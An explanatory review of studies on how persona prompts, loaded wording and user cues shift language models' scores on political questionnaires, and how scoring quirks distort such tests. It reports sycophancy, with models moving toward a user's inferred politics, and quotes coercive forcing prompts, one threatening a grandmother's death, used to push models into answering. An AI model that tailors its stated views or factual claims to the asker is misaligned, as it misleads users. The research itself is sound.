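# How prompt framing changes the political positions of language models, and where it stops working

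## What it means to steer a model's politics with words

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them political questions. The answers depend a good deal on the text around the question. A chatbot asked only whether the rich should pay more tax will often give a hedged answer that leans slightly left. If the user adds one sentence telling it to answer as a libertarian, the same unaltered model can argue that taxation takes what people have earned.

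Steering means changing the political position a model expresses by changing the prompt (the text the model receives), not the model itself. A frame is any part of the prompt that carries the political signal. A model's baseline is the position it expresses when the prompt contains no frame.

### Why a prompt can change the answer

Companies build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of human writing. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the result as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. The system draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The training text came from people of many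 political persuasions, so a model that predicts it well must be able to continue a trade union leaflet roughly as a trade unionist would, and a free-market column roughly as its columnist would. Whose writing it imitates depends on the text so far.

Shanahan and colleagues picture the model as holding a distribution over characters, which narrows as a conversation proceeds. For an answer $a$, a prompt $x$ and possible speakers $k$, one could write this as

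$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(a \mid k, x).$$

A frame mainly changes $P(k \mid x)$, the weight the model gives to each speaker $k$ given the prompt $x$. The words "You are a libertarian" put more weight on speakers who talk like libertarians, so the answer shifts toward what they would say. The formula is only a paraphrase of the original description, and it does not require the network to store an actual list of speakers.

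A model that has only been pre-trained has no settled manner of its own. One early way to make such a model act as an assistant was a kind of framing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a prompt made of fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaves helpfully, which the model then continues in the same way. Post-training, the second stage, adjusts the network so that the Assistant follows instructions and replies more as the developer wants. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argue that post-training refines one character the model could already simulate and leaves it able to simulate others, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

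In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, recorded the average internal activity for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. Roles such as ghost and bard were at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultant end. When the researchers pushed the internal activity slightly towards the ghost and bard end, the models became more likely to take on a role completely, without mentioning that they were an AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character. They studied harmful and bizarre behaviour rather than politics, but their result makes it less surprising that a short instruction can change a model's political answers.

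In most models, the default character leans left of centre on standard questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found this for all six models they tested, on three instruments. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, and the eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant margin. The lean may not extend to concrete decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models fill in a questionnaire and vote on Swiss referenda, and on the referenda they agreed most with centrist parties. Some of the lean plausibly comes from the training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in that text and the stances models express, but over only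 eight policy issues.

### Four kinds of frame, and who can apply them

The simplest way to frame the question "Should the state cap rents?" is to assign the model a role, as in "You are a libertarian. Should the state cap rents?" An instruction to answer as a described person, or as the holder of a named ideology, is called a persona prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used persona prompts of 70 to 250 words, written in the second person ("You believe...") so that the model would answer as the persona instead of describing the persona's views.

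A premise builds a political assumption into the question, as in "Now that landlords take half of what people earn, should the state cap rents?" Loaded wording changes the vocabulary but not the policy, describing a rent cap either as protecting tenants from rent hikes or as imposing price controls on property owners. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested pairs such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They caution that the two terms in a pair may not mean quite the same thing, because a label can imply a claim. The line between loaded wording and a premise is therefore blurry in practice.

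A user cue gives the model information about the person asking, but no role to play. Törnberg and Schimmel, for instance, placed the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before otherwise identical questions. A model that argues like a libertarian because it was asked to play one is following an instruction, but if it does so unasked because the user is a libertarian, researchers treat the shift as a form of sycophancy (moving towards what the user seems to want to hear).

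Chatbot users often see only part of the prompt. A developer or platform that builds a product on the model places a system prompt before the conversation, and a persona prompt put there affects every exchange that follows. Users can also assign a persona in their own messages. Premises and loaded words are usually part of the user's question, often without any intent to steer the model, though a developer could write either into the system prompt. User cues come from what people mention about themselves, or from the platform, if it keeps a profile of past conversations and feeds it to the model. Bućan and colleagues point out that when software builds such a profile and tunes it automatically, it can set a political default that no one wrote down.

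Model makers rank instructions to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an authority level for each instruction. Some rules bind everyone, while developers (firms that build on OpenAI's models) and users can change the many defaults below them. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users. So if a user asks for a Marxist answer, a system prompt they cannot see may already have ruled it out.

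### One question from four sets of premises

The table gives a constructed example, not experimental output, of what a model should produce when it successfully adopts a role. Each row presents one version of a tradition whose members disagree on many points.

| Frame | Premise (value) | Premise (claim of fact) | Inference | Conclusion on rent caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social democratic | Everyone is owed a secure home they can afford | Moving is costly, so tenants bargain from weakness; a moderate cap that exempts new buildings does not stop construction | A cap protects tenants and costs few homes | Yes, a moderate cap, with public building alongside |
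| Libertarian | Owners may set the terms on which they let their property | Caps lead landlords to withdraw flats and skimp on repairs | A cap overrides a right and also hurts tenants | No; let people build more |
| Nationalist | The state's first duty in housing is to its own citizens | Foreign investors and new arrivals push up rents | Citizens are paying for pressure from outside, so the state should shield them | Yes, for citizens' homes, with limits on foreign buyers |
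| Marxist | No one should draw an income from owning what others need to live | Rent moves wages to owners, who will find ways round a cap for as long as they own the housing | A cap slows the transfer without ending it | Yes, as a stopgap on the way to common ownership |

The claims of fact can be tested, at least in principle, but the value premises cannot. A reader can check the inferences without sharing the politics. The conclusions are recommendations that rest on both values and facts.

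The social democrat, the nationalist and the Marxist all answer with some form of yes. A questionnaire that only offers options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" might record the same answer for all three, and the score would not show most of their differences.

The arguments also depend on facts to different degrees. If caps turned out not to drive flats off the market, the libertarian could still oppose them, because the property right is enough for that conclusion. The social democrat's position depends more on the evidence. If even a moderate cap sharply reduced construction, someone who wants everyone housed would have a reason to oppose it. The two also disagree about how caps affect the supply of homes, and the answer to that question should depend on evidence, not on who is speaking. A model that changes its value premise when the frame changes is presenting a viewpoint.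 If it also changes its account of construction and vacancies, and not just which facts it stresses, it is giving different users different factual claims.

### How a frame gives way

Frames do not always work. The clearest failure is when the model refuses to answer the question or take on the role. Lu and colleagues separately graded a halfway case, in which the model shows some traits of the role but still identifies itself as an AI.

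A neutral answer differs from a non-answer because the model replies, but it picks the middle option or lists arguments for and against without choosing. The two are easy to confuse when collecting data. Bućan and colleagues found that their software had recorded unreadable replies as neutral. After they fixed this, their seven models chose the neutral option for about 38% of items at baseline and about 2% under the most radical economic-left persona. However, they had told the models to pick one of five labels, and free writing leaves more room to hedge.

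In a factual correction, the model rejects a claim made in the frame, whether or not it stays in the role. Suppose a prompt asks for a nationalist case for rent caps and asserts that foreigners own most of a city's flats, when they own few. A model that gives the true share has corrected the frame, but it can still argue that citizens should come first.

Saturation is the point at which a stronger frame moves a model no further, or moves it less. Five of the seven models in Bućan and colleagues' study gave less left-wing economic answers as a revolutionary leftist than under the next milder version of the persona, though on average the models still finished near the left end of the scale. Movement in the wrong direction is a worse failure, because it leaves the answer further from the requested position than the baseline was. Frames can also shift views they don't mention. In a follow-up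 test, Bućan and colleagues used a persona that was economically right-wing and favoured strong government, with no mention of social tradition, and every model moved into the traditionalist half of the social scale.

In drift back to the default, the model starts in the role and gradually returns to its usual position as the conversation goes on. Neither Bućan and colleagues nor Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could have observed this, because neither study followed a model through a long conversation. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the Assistant, for example when a user is in emotional distress, so their findings are not evidence that political roles wear off.

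### An expressed position is not a belief

It is harder to infer a belief from a model's political answer than from a person's. If a person tells a pollster that the state should cap rents, the pollster can reasonably assume the person believes it and expect much the same answer next week. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes or no until the player gives up, and then names something that fits all its answers. If the player has the system generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not settled on one at the start. They argue that the same is true of character, and that when a model drops a role, there is no authentic voice underneath. A libertarian answer to a libertarian prompt is therefore evidence of what the model can produce under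 that prompt.

Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to speak of the beliefs of the Assistant as a character, even if one should be wary of ascribing beliefs to the network that generates it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology. This view has some support, because default positions can be quite steady. Over the four stages of the role-play scenarios in *PoliticsBench*, no model's overall score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. A character that consistent is useful for prediction, but it is the character that training and the prompt bring out, and a different prompt may bring out another.

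Even the baseline may contain a hidden frame. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was probably asking an unmarked survey question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats favour in 75% of cases. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that such reports may not match the computation that produces an answer. They still regard the left lean as real under the prompts auditors normally use, but they do not think it can be read as a position the model would express to whoever is asking.

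## How political questionnaires score a model, and what distorts the score

Much of the evidence on political framing comes from the Political Compass Test (PCT), a questionnaire online since 2001. It lists 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and the respondent marks each one "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). To find out whether a frame worked, researchers usually give a model the test with and without the frame and compare the coordinates. Anything else that moves the coordinates can then be mistaken for an effect of the frame.

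### From 62 answers to two coordinates

The website does not publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the coordinates that came back. They fitted the model on 322 of the sets and checked it on the other 50, where its typical error was about 0.003 points. The rule is a plain sum:

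$$C = b + \sum_q w_q(a_q)$$

Here $C$ is the coordinate on one axis, $a_q$ is the answer to item $q$, $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points that item gives for that answer, and $b$ is a constant.

Eighteen items count only on the economic axis, 43 count only on the social axis, and the remaining one, about stopping "predator multinationals" from creating monopolies, counts on neither. Both axes are 20 points long, so each economic item has a larger effect because there are fewer of them. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average (18 × 1.11 ≈ 20) and the social coordinate by 0.47 (43 × 0.47 ≈ 20).

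If a frame reverses five economic answers from one extreme to the other, all in the same political direction, the model's economic score moves 5 × 1.11 ≈ 5.6 points. Reversing five social answers in the same way moves its social score only 5 × 0.47 ≈ 2.4 points. The economic shift is more than twice as large, even though the frame changed the same number of answers. A large economic shift alongside a small social one is therefore weak evidence that the model's economic answers are easier to steer.

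*Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) includes a full table of item weights, taken from earlier work by Motoki and colleagues. Under these weights, whether a model agrees or disagrees with an item affects its score more than how strongly it does so. On a typical economic item where agreement counts as left-wing, changing "disagree" to "agree" moves the coordinate about 0.6 points to the left, and changing "agree" to "strongly agree" moves it only another 0.25.

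The same weights show what happens to a respondent who ignores the statements and always gives the same answer:

| Answer to all 62 items | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Always "agree" | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Always "disagree" | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Always "strongly disagree" | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of many runs) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Always agreeing is not neutral because agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of the 43 social items and the libertarian answer on only 12. On the economic axis the items split nine to nine, so the effect nearly cancels. (Debevc and colleagues attach the figure of +4.36 to a model that always picks "strongly disagree", but under the printed weights it belongs to "strongly agree".)

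Random answers average out to the centre on both axes. But based on the variances Debevc and colleagues report, a single random run would typically land about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

A score near the centre is hard to interpret because strong answers in opposite directions can cancel out. Gemma 3 1B (1 billion parameters), the smallest of the eight models in the study, scored close to (0, 0) even though it chose one of the two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of items. Half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, the share expected by chance. For Gemma 3 27B (27 billion parameters), the share was about 70%, so its left-libertarian score does reflect a pattern in its answers.

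### How much the set-up moves the result

Debevc and colleagues gave the test to four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models. They varied eight features of the prompt, including the language (14 in all), the wording of the instruction, the answer labels (such as capital letters or numbers) and the order of the options. With a persona in the prompt, these features allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers sampled 300 for each condition so that every setting of each feature appeared about equally often. For each item, they computed the expected score from the probabilities the model gave to the four answer labels, rather than having it write out an answer.

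They identify instruction wording, language and answer format as the strongest influences. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Putting the options before the question had a consistently smaller effect, and compressing the larger models to save memory made little difference to them. Assigning an ideology can move the larger models by several points, so a half-point shift is small by comparison, but it is enough to hide the effect of a subtle frame, such as one loaded word.

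Language can matter more for particular models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the PCT to five commercial and open models in English, Spanish and French, and averaged each model's scores over a neutral prompt and five Argentine political personas. GPT-3.5 scored 1.0 point further right economically in Spanish than in English, and 2.2 points further right in French. It was left of GPT-4o in English but right of it in Spanish. The newer GPT-5.2 showed no clear economic shift but scored 0.6 points more libertarian in Spanish than in English, and 0.7 points more in French. The results cannot show how much of these differences comes from the models and how much from the translated questionnaires.

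One of the introductory texts in the Debevc study shows how the scoring rule can make a general tendency to agree look like a political shift. The text instructed the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in a chat format, their social scores were more authoritarian with this text in all 12 variants tested, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Without a persona, agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale, and agreement with a statement in favour of astrology rose by 1.20. The most likely explanation is that the models had become more willing to agree with any statement, which the PCT mostly scores as authoritarian.

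### Answer randomness and prompt sensitivity

If a model gets different scores on different runs, the scatter has two possible sources. Debevc and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}[C \mid s]\big]}_{\text{answer randomness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

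Here $s$ is one version of the prompt. Answer randomness is how much the score varies across repeated runs of the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. Prompt sensitivity is how much the average score varies from one prompt to another.

Suppose a model's economic score averages −2 under one wording and −4 under another, with a variance of 1 around each average. Each average is one point from the overall mean of −3, so prompt sensitivity adds another variance of 1, for a total of 2. A researcher who ran only the first wording a hundred times would get a very precise estimate, but it would still be a point away from the average over both wordings, and nothing in the data would show this.

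Many studies set the model's temperature to zero, so it always picks the most likely token. This removes randomness from the answers and makes the results look stable. But in the larger models, total scatter stayed about the same at every temperature Debevc and colleagues examined. At low temperatures, more of that scatter came from sensitivity to the prompt. For example, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49% will say "agree" every time at temperature zero, but a trivial rewording can shift the probabilities enough that it says "disagree" every time.

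### Forced choice against open text

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) first raised the criticism that forced choice and open text give different results. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the PCT, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Some researchers defended this as a way to bring out a model's real leanings. Röttger and colleagues objected that a side the model takes only under pressure is poor evidence about the model.

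The researchers first showed ten models the four options without requiring them to choose one. Four models never gave a usable answer, and the model that answered most often gave one on about three quarters of the items. The researchers then read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals to answer. In 63 the model argued both sides, and in 22 it argued one side without picking an option. Most of these replies had political content that the Political Compass Test cannot score.

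The effect of adding pressure to the prompt varied by model. The strongest version told the model to choose "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". Mistral 7B (version 0.1) complied fully with every forcing prompt, the GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Newer models comply more readily. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, using a different prompt, got usable answers from GPT-5.2 at least 99.6% of the time in English and Spanish. This solves the problem of missing data but doesn't resolve the objection about what a forced answer means.

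Even when models were forced to choose an answer, small changes in wording moved the result. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral how it "perceives" a statement rather than for its "perspective", its position went from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

The researchers then removed the options and asked the two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human readers at least 99% of the time. On 19 items, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed under multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 items. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any item.

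Röttger and colleagues describe the free-text answers as generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. The libertarian shift may simply reflect more disagreement, because the test scores disagreement with most social items as libertarian. If a model switched from "agree" to "disagree" on social items picked at random, 72% of the switches (31 out of 43) would count as libertarian. Of the actual changes on social items, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Mistral went in the libertarian direction. With only 13 changed social items per model, those figures are about what a blanket switch to disagreement would produce. The economic items do not have this imbalance, and about two thirds of the changes on them went to the right, but that figure is based on even fewer items.

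Debevc and colleagues combined the two formats on newer models. The model first answered in its own words, and a follow-up prompt then asked which of the four options best fitted that answer. Compared with choosing directly, this moved scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards libertarian, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. When Qwen models also reasoned before answering, the gap from direct choice grew to 1.9 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social axis. These sizes are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats.

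In a better-supported comparison, Qwen's answers were 0.33 points further left in reasoning mode than in non-reasoning mode, and their social scores varied only about half as much from prompt to prompt. Because the position also shifted, reasoning mode can't be treated as just a more consistent measure of the same position. The two modes also ran at different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning itself may not have caused these differences.

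Some researchers know of these problems and still use the forced-choice PCT. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons, and limits its conclusions to positions on the PCT. It also cites evidence that different questionnaires agree. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 models four political tests and found that their average score was left of centre on every test. This supports the finding that models lean left by default, but it is weaker evidence of how far they lean, because the tests are all multiple-choice and could share the distortions of that format.

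A distortion cancels out of a comparison between framed and unframed prompts only if it shifts both scores by the same amount. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested whether this holds for language and found that it does not. For GPT-5.2, switching from English to Spanish moved the economic score 0.75 points to the left under one persona and 1.8 points to the right under another.

### Text that should not matter

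Two studies from 2025 tested changes that should have no political effect. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small open models, using ten prompt wordings and varying temperature and other settings for how the software picks tokens. The wording clearly affected the average scores, but the settings hardly did. This fits the variance split, in which temperature mainly changes the form of the scatter.

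They then trained each model further on eight datasets, four with political text and four without. Scores shifted significantly in most cases, and about as often after the neutral text as after the political text. The same pattern appeared on another questionnaire, 8 Values. A change in PCT score after an intervention therefore does not show that the intervention had any political content. Kamal and colleagues add that people do not change their answers when a question is reworded, but they did not test any people. Röttger and colleagues, citing survey research, make the more careful claim that wording affects people, but much less than it affects models.

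In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) give the more direct warning for anyone studying prompts. They put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each PCT statement and asked for an opinion in free text. Six of the articles were about everyday objects, six about musical genres and six about US presidents. They tested each paragraph with every combination of ten question wordings and four phrases pressing the model to take a side, then compared the resulting 40 scores with those from the same prompts without the paragraph.

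In a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse less, a paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.2 points to the right. Paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates each moved it by about 1 point. A paragraph about gospel music moved the social score 1.5 points towards authoritarian, which may reflect the music's association with Christianity. The paragraph about Donald Trump had the largest effect, moving the scores 5.3 points to the right and 3.0 towards authoritarian.

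The model occasionally wrote as if it were the object, in one case a sink, so accidental role-play may explain part of the effect. The object paragraphs had little effect on Mistral models, and the study tried only one description of each object, so the 1-point figure does not apply generally. Still, in at least one model, text with no evident politics can shift the score by more than a change of language usually does.

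### What a sound test of framing needs

A persona prompt adds both political content and extra text to a bare question, so the controls should include non-political text of similar length. They should include more than one such text, since tables and jazz had different effects. The bare question is still worth running, but it isn't a perfectly neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models tend to assume its author is an academic.

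Repeating the same prompt measures how much a model's answers vary at random, and rewording it measures how much they depend on the wording. Both the frame and the question need several wordings, and every wording of the question should appear with and without the frame, so that only the frame differs in each comparison. Reversing the order of the options in half the runs guards against any tendency to favour the first one. Researchers who can read the answer probabilities directly, as Debevc and colleagues did, don't need repeats for multiple-choice questions, but they still need them for free-text answers.

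Running both answer formats shows whether a frame changes what the model writes or only which label it picks. Free text takes much more computation. The Debevc team used about 40 hours of processor time for direct scoring and 672 for the chat version, which covered only English. Free text also adds a source of error, because a person or a program has to convert it into a score. The classifier that D'Avenia and Basile used matched a human reader on 91% of a sample. When models in the Debevc study mapped their own text to an option, the option matched their stated stance in 95% of cases overall, but in only 75% for the smallest model.

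Missing answers need the most care because the usual ways of handling them can shift the score. The software of Bućan and colleagues at first recorded them as neutral, which makes a model look moderate. Kamal and colleagues discarded every test with an unanswered item, which left 2,693 of a planned 2,880 tests and favoured the prompts and models that answer everything. Leaving unanswered items out of the sum can also shift the score. In the weights that Levy Yeyati and colleagues print, "agree" is worth zero on every item, so omitting an item has the same effect as marking it "agree". Their study lost too few answers for this to matter, but a model that refused all 62 items would score +0.4 and +2.4, which is mildly authoritarian.

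It is better to count refusals, unreadable replies and balanced answers separately, and to compare the framed and unframed conditions only on items the model answered in both. Researchers can also report how far the score would move if every missing answer were at one extreme or the other. In the study by D'Avenia and Basile, the unaltered Llama model took no clear stance in about 35% of its replies. If those replies were spread evenly over the test, about six economic items would lack a clear answer and the economic score would be uncertain by some 7 points, which is more than the effect of the Trump paragraph on the altered model.

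## Questionnaire experiments that assign the model an ideology

In May 2026, Bućan and colleagues tested persona prompts on seven commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They used twelve personas, covering four directions (economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths each. The mild versions used hedged language. The strongest left-wing version, the "Revolutionary Economic Leftist", treated all wealth as structural theft, and the strongest authoritarian one described human nature as dangerous and control as salvation.

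The researchers used 8values instead of the PCT. It is a similar public quiz with 70 statements. Each model took it ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers. The quiz has four scales from 0 to 100, on which higher scores mean further left (economic), world over nation (diplomatic), liberty over authority (government) and progress over tradition (society). It scores authority and tradition separately, whereas the PCT puts both on its social axis.

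### How much of the score comes from the persona

The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in scores came from the persona and how much from the model. They used a measure called eta-squared:

$$\eta^2_{\text{factor}} = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall average, and $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the part of that sum that one factor accounts for.

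The persona accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic scale and 93% on the society scale. Differences in how much the same persona moved each model (the interaction between persona and model) accounted for another 8% and 5%, while differences between the models' average scores accounted for only 2.5% and 0.7%.

The persona's share is high partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite ends of the political range. Suppose two models have average scores of 60 and 70, and one mild persona raises each model's score by five points while another lowers it by five. The persona and the model then each explain half of the variation in scores. If the personas instead move each score by 40 points, the persona's share rises to 40² / (40² + 5²), or about 98%, even though the models are still ten points apart.

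Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the design inflates the persona's share, but they argue that the model's small share is a real finding, because a model whose answers shifted less under the personas would have raised it. This is only partly right, because the shares add up to a fixed total, so extreme personas shrink the model's share even if the models differ a lot. A model that shifted less would also have shown up mainly in the interaction between model and persona.

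All seven models moved from their baseline positions. Averaged over the twelve personas, the distance from baseline on the economic and society scales together ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi and Qwen. These averages are too uncertain to rank models whose results are close.

The researchers gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no political content to check whether any long text would have had the same effect. It moved the model 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four strongest political personas. This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the shifts, although the test covered only one neutral text and one model.

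### The opposite result from the same questionnaire

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also used 8values. They gave seven models ten versions of the instruction, adapted from the paraphrases of Röttger and colleagues. On the 8values economic scale, the choice of model explained 98% of the variation and the instruction wording explained 0.4%. On the PCT, the choice of model explained 97% on the economic axis and 95% on the social axis.

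The two results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Sakhawat and colleagues reworded the instruction but never assigned an ideology, so the largest remaining differences were between the models' default positions. Bućan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the assigned ideology. Together, the studies suggest that rewording a prompt rarely hides the difference between two models' default scores, while assigning an explicit political role easily outweighs that difference.

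The small effect of wording is compatible with the finding of Röttger and colleagues that paraphrases flip many individual answers, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel when the answers are added up. A half-point shift also explains little of the variation if the models are several points apart.

### How far a model moves and where it ends up

A frame's effect can look large or small depending on the measure. Displacement is the distance between the framed score and the baseline. Proximity is the distance between the framed score and the target, so a smaller value is better.

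Suppose a model has a baseline score of 65 on a scale from 0 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left). A left-wing prompt raises the score to 92, and a right-wing prompt lowers it to 12. The right-wing prompt moves the model further, by 53 points compared with 27, but the left-wing prompt brings it closer to its target, leaving it 8 points short rather than 12.

The results of Bućan and colleagues for the strongest personas follow this pattern on the economic scale:

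| Persona | Displacement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

Displacement here combines movement on the economic and society scales, while the distance from the target uses only the economic scale for the first two personas and only the society scale for the other two.

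Six of the seven models started on the left half of the economic scale, so a right-wing persona had further to move them than a left-wing one. Bućan and colleagues argue that when studies report larger shifts to the right, the difference may therefore reflect where the models started rather than how readily they follow each instruction. This complicates the common claim that models are easier to push right than left.

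A result from Debevc and colleagues supports this with a different questionnaire, the PCT, where −10 is furthest left. Gemma 3 12B had a baseline economic score of −2.7, compared with +6.9 under a laissez-faire persona and −7.4 under a Marxist one. The laissez-faire persona moved the score about twice as far as the Marxist persona did, but the Marxist score was slightly closer to its end of the scale.

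Another fair way to compare the prompts is by the share of the available distance each one covers. In the invented example, the left-wing prompt covers 27 of 35 points (77%) and the right-wing prompt covers 53 of 65 (82%). For Gemma, the shares are about 65% to the left and 76% to the right. By this standard the right-wing prompts work somewhat better, but the gap is much smaller than when measured by displacement.

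The models' starting point does not explain the results for authority and liberty. In the table, the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian persona did and brought them closer to the target. The same is true on the government scale, which these personas addressed most directly. The models started near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, which is 89% of the available distance, and the libertarian persona moved them to about 85, which is 67%.

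Bućan and colleagues stress that every persona moved the scores in the requested direction, so the models could also be steered toward liberty, but the authoritarian persona clearly worked better. This difference could come from the models or from how the personas were worded, because the study used only one wording for each direction and strength.

### 200,000 personas and two political labels

Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested a much shorter frame. They took 200,000 brief character descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written personas, and had four small open models answer the PCT as each character. They then added a political label to every description and repeated the test, so a retired Olympic athlete, for example, became a right-authoritarian or left-libertarian one.

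In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, the same team repeated the experiment with those four models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three others with at least 70 billion. This produced about 260 million answers. The software allowed only the four answer options, so the models could not refuse.

Even without a political label, the personas spread the models' scores over part of the compass. The researchers divided the compass into a grid and measured coverage, the share of cells that contained at least one persona. Coverage ranged from 14% to 35% for the small models and from 37% to 49% for the large ones. It rose from 35% at 8 billion parameters to 49% at 70 billion in the Llama 3.1 family, and from 14% to 37% in Qwen 2.5.

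A cell counts as covered if even one of the 200,000 personas lands in it, so coverage measures how far a model's positions can spread. Most personas stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant at every model size. The comparison also covers only two model families with two sizes each, and the larger versions may have had different post-training from the smaller ones.

Occupations and interests affected the scores too. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, personas connected with history tended to score further left than average, and business personas further right. Much of the difference came from a few economic statements, such as one about whether people should be able to buy and sell land. But some of the original persona descriptions mention politics, so the study does not show that occupation alone caused the shift.

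The next table gives the average change, in PCT points, when the researchers added each label. Negative numbers mean movement left on the economic axis and towards libertarian on the social axis.

| Model | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.7 | −1.3 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −1.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
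| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.8 | −0.4 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.1 | −1.1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.9 | −1.9 | +5.2 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.8 | −2.4 | +5.6 | +6.9 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the requested direction, but the left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right economically. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right with the left-libertarian label than with the right-authoritarian one.

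The shifts are measured from the baseline, so a left-leaning baseline can explain why the left-libertarian shifts were small, but not why some went in the wrong direction. The word "libertarian" may have caused those. In American politics it usually means someone who favours free markets, and a small model might give that association more weight than the word "left" beside it. Bernardelle and colleagues caution more generally that a model may not understand a label as the test defines it. Testing "left" and "libertarian" separately would help to show whether this is the cause.

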